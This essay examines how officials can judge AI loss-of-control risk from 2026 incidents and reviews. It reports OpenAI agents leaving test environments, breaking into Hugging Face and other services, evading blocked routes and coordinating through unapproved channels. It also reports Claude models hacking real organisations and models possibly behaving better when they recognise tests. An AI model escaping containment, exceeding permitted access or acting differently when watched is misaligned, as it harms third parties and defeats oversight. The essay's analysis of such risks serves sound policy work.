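A developer can prove that a model can hack by letting it hack something once, as Anthropic did in its bank demonstration for Representative Garbarino. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate because it concerns what a model does without being asked. To show it, a presenter has to arrange the conditions, for example by giving the model an impossible task, switching off its safeguards and leaving it a way out. A sceptical official can then fairly object that the presenter got the result they set up. If the presenter arranges nothing, the model will most likely behave well for the hour the official is there.

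Real incidents are more convincing, but they happen inside companies, and outsiders can rarely repeat them. The July incident involved a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first disclosure that it had since deactivated and encrypted the prototype. This was a sensible precaution, but now no government can test the prototype unless OpenAI decrypts it.

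A test that finds no misbehaviour is also hard to interpret, because the model may have recognised the test and behaved better because of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 20% of runs when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If testers run it 43 times and it recognises the test every time, they will see no violations.

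| Share of runs that the model recognises as tests | Rule-breaking runs the testers should expect | Rule-breaking in real work |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 9 | 20% |
| Half | about 4 | 20% |
| Nine in ten | about 1 | 20% |

Testers would see a big improvement from the first row to the last, although the model behaves equally badly in real work in all three. They would also see about one bad run if training had really cut rule-breaking to 2%. In a similar case, AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains why newer models behaved better in tests than Claude Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Testers can investigate this by making the tests harder to recognise and seeing whether the bad behaviour returns.

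### What officials learned, and when

The public first learned of the OpenAI incident from the victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. It announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own. Several of its models had been taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards and had searched other companies' computers for the answers. The day before this disclosure, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which a model got out of its test environment and posted to a public website, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

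Officials who depend on a developer's disclosures learn nothing about an incident that the developer has missed, and OpenAI was poorly placed to warn them sooner about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams had seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how serious this was. The company found the agents after an alert on 19 July. It also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

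| Date in 2026 | Who made it public | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI | A model had got out of its test environment in a separate incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models had attacked Hugging Face |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The models had also got into a few accounts on other services |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude had broken into three organisations during tests |
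| 4 August | AISI | Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task in AISI's own tests |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A full report, including signs that the company had missed since May |
| 9 September | Anthropic | A fourth break-in, dating from January |
| 23 October | Anthropic and AISI | Separate studies of Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's tests |

Many governments had little information except the companies' own posts. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, relied on information from OpenAI when it warned in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) that the incident had affected more organisations than OpenAI first reported.

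AISI's disclosure is different because a government tester saw the behaviour first-hand. Its staff had given Mythos 5 a hacking challenge, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the challenge in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With only 43 runs, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. British ministers could ask their own civil servants for the records, while American legislators had to rely on Anthropic to provide those of its incidents.

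### Altman's briefings

Sam Altman was already due to visit Washington when OpenAI disclosed the incident. That day, the company's head of global public affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that Altman would brief the administration and legislators the following week. The briefings would partly cover a new family of models, which Lehane expected to have "really interesting capabilities", particularly for work. *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), the Bloomberg story about the visit in Claims Journal, does not mention the break-in.

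Altman met several senators on 29 July and said afterwards that they had discussed the hack "a little bit". It was not the focus of that day's meetings, according to The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026), though Altman said there had been many other meetings about it. He and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were also due to see Mark Warner, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Warner's spokesperson would not say what was on the agenda. OpenAI had planned to talk about its next product, which left less time for the hack. The senators could have raised the hack themselves, but some may have cared more about jobs.

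President Trump told reporters "We're looking at controls" but said he did not want to stop companies from building new models. A Republican and a Democrat introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government intervene when an advanced model escapes human control or threatens lives, infrastructure or the economy. Other legislators proposed independent security audits before release. The government can only use a kill switch if it knows that a model is out of control. In July, even OpenAI did not know until more than a week after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. Audits would help more with that problem if they also covered models that a company uses only internally.

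### Anthropic's changing explanation

Anthropic found its own incidents by searching the records of 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It announced that in three of them Claude had broken into a real organisation. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains in a correction that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet.

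Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident. The company found it in August while gathering records to share with METR for an outside review, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model, and alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. At the end of August, the company conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that the incidents were not "operational issues alone". noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* compares the July statement with the company's September assessment, which contradicts it.

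According to Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whose account Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked back this explanation. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

The two explanations call for different policies. If Claude attacked real organisations only because someone had left a connection open, legislators need only ask for better test environments. If its training was also at fault, they need to know how Anthropic trains its models and whether the next one will be worse. Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting itself in public, but a bill based on the letter would have dealt only with test environments.

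In an August letter, Representative Greg Casar's office asked Anthropic whether it had checked the test environment of its partner, Irregular, and why Irregular had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic replied, among other things, that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented them. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" without the logs, and complained that the company had shared very little about its follow-up experiments. There may be good reason not to publish the logs, since they might help other hackers or expose the victims' data, but Anthropic could still show them to congressional staff in private.

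### Confidential work in Washington and questions from Brussels

Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that by early August the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while legislators attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that large companies had read the framework but most open-source developers had not, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted it made public. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

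Companies may tell officials more when their rivals cannot hear it, so a confidential process could leave a few people in the White House better informed. But it does not help state regulators or desk officers in allied countries, who cannot find out what the companies promised or whether anybody checked.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the administration also wants to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tests them. That could delay evidence on loss of control from one of the few sources other than developers.

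European officials have also had to ask the companies. By mid-October the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report cited by The Next Web. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission may have to rely on what the companies choose to tell it.

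### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR has given officials the most detailed outside view of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the company's evidence was inadequate. The argument drew on a staff survey in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR relied partly on its own tests of the model, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

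Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also concluded in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and they considered Anthropic's report inadequate for ruling misalignment out. An official who remembers only the word "low" will miss that this reassurance is temporary. It will weaken as models become more capable, though good alignment training might still keep those models safe.

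It therefore matters how fast the models are improving. METR studied this at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

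The main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

If models would need another 12 months at the old pace to become able to cause a catastrophe, they would need about 11 months at 1.1 times that pace, six at 1.9 times and four at 2.9 times. An official who updates a threat assessment once a year could miss the change at any of these speeds.

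In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was defensible, but readers could not tell from it whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97.

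METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety rules. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

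METR also reported in October that there were gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents.

### Redaction and METR's independence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration of Anthropic's AI R&D. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which important evidence it could not discuss. But officials cannot check how METR weighed the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

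Anthropic has a good reason for its redactions, since publishing its methods could speed up everybody's research and leave less time to deal with the risks. That reason also makes the redactions hard to interpret. In Milgrom's example of verifiable disclosure, buyers assume the worst about a seller who hides a test score. Officials can't safely do this with Anthropic, because it would hide a commercial secret whether the secret made it look careful or careless. They would do better to ask to see the evidence privately. Government testers such as CAISI's don't compete with Anthropic, so its commercial reason for the redactions wouldn't prevent it from showing them the full version.

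The terms of these reviews have varied. For the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four developers, noted any additional redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The November assessment relied more on information about how Anthropic does its research, which competitors would especially want.

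Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw, and close personal ties to the industry. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Amodei has compared outside evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

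METR's reviews don't look like attempts to please Anthropic. But Gyges is right that the comparison with banks is weak, because bank supervisors have legal powers and METR needs Anthropic's permission.

### The case that the risk is overstated

Sceptics can reasonably argue that the companies had been careless with their test environments and that better security would solve most of the problem. Axios observed in July that the models in both companies' incidents seemed to concentrate on their assigned tests rather than pursue goals of their own. These were hacking tests with reduced safeguards, so the hacking itself is not very surprising. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. Hugging Face also detected the intrusion and stopped it.

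The claim that the models kept to their tests looked weaker after OpenAI's August report. The report describes agents communicating through unapproved channels, and some of them straying from their own tests to help the group, though others refused to join in. A model that will break into a company to pass a test is also dangerous even if it has no goals of its own. The hundredfold reduction is good news for customers but less reassuring about the strongest models, because developers run those internally first, and in July OpenAI was running them without those protections.

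Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, expects worse incidents. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every frontier developer underinvest in safety. Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, which Benton partly attributes to luck. He has inside knowledge of the industry, but the July incident cannot confirm his forecast. It shows what models did under one company's poor safeguards, not how quickly companies will improve them.

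The incident fits only part of the definition of loss of control. The agents acted outside OpenAI's intentions, and when its security staff closed some of their routes in early July, the agents soon found others. But the staff did not yet understand what was happening. Once OpenAI understood, it began shutting the tests down, and its report does not describe any agent resisting. The company calls the incident a "warning shot", which seems about right.

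### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

An incident like this embarrasses the developer but also advertises the power of its models. In its first disclosure, OpenAI called the break-in "unprecedented", mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. Anthropic said in August that the world would benefit if companies found a way to coordinate the pace of development. That may well be true, but a leading company could also gain from an agreement that stopped its rivals from catching up.

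Developers also have good reasons to play an incident down. Customers might leave, regulators might step in, and Anthropic had filed by late October to sell shares to the public. Words such as "misconfiguration" suit a company in that position. Altman's public statement described "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". Fatimah (2026) reported it under a much more alarming headline, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Officials who read only the statement might have treated the event as a computer security problem.

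Since companies can gain either way, officials should give more weight to admissions a company would rather not make. Examples include OpenAI's account of the signs it had missed since May and Anthropic's disclosure, discussed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, that some of its agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's assurance to Casar about its safeguards deserves less weight, because it was convenient for the company and nobody outside could test it.

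### How officials rate the risk

Officials' public reactions give mixed signals about how seriously they take loss of control. In 2025, when some officials thought progress had levelled off, the Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The escape OpenAI disclosed surely counts as one, and within days of the disclosure legislators were proposing a kill switch and the president was talking about controls. Gold (2026) wrote in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* that by late September, after reports of further incidents and breaches in the public sector, technology executives visiting Washington were still "more likely to be fêted than reprimanded". The administration continued to reject sweeping rules.

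These reactions show little about how likely officials think a catastrophe is. Officials may oppose strict rules for fear of losing to China even if they think one is quite likely, or support a kill switch as a precaution with few drawbacks even if they think the risk is remote. A survey could separate officials' risk estimates from their policy views by asking for probabilities, such as the chance that a developer will lose control of a model for more than a week before the end of 2027. Researchers could later compare answers to such specific questions with what happened.

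Until then, METR's reviews offer a rough standard. By that standard, officials overrate the risk if they think the Anthropic models METR reviewed were likely to cause a catastrophe, and underrate it if they blame the 2026 incidents on faulty test environments or expect the risk to stay low as models improve.
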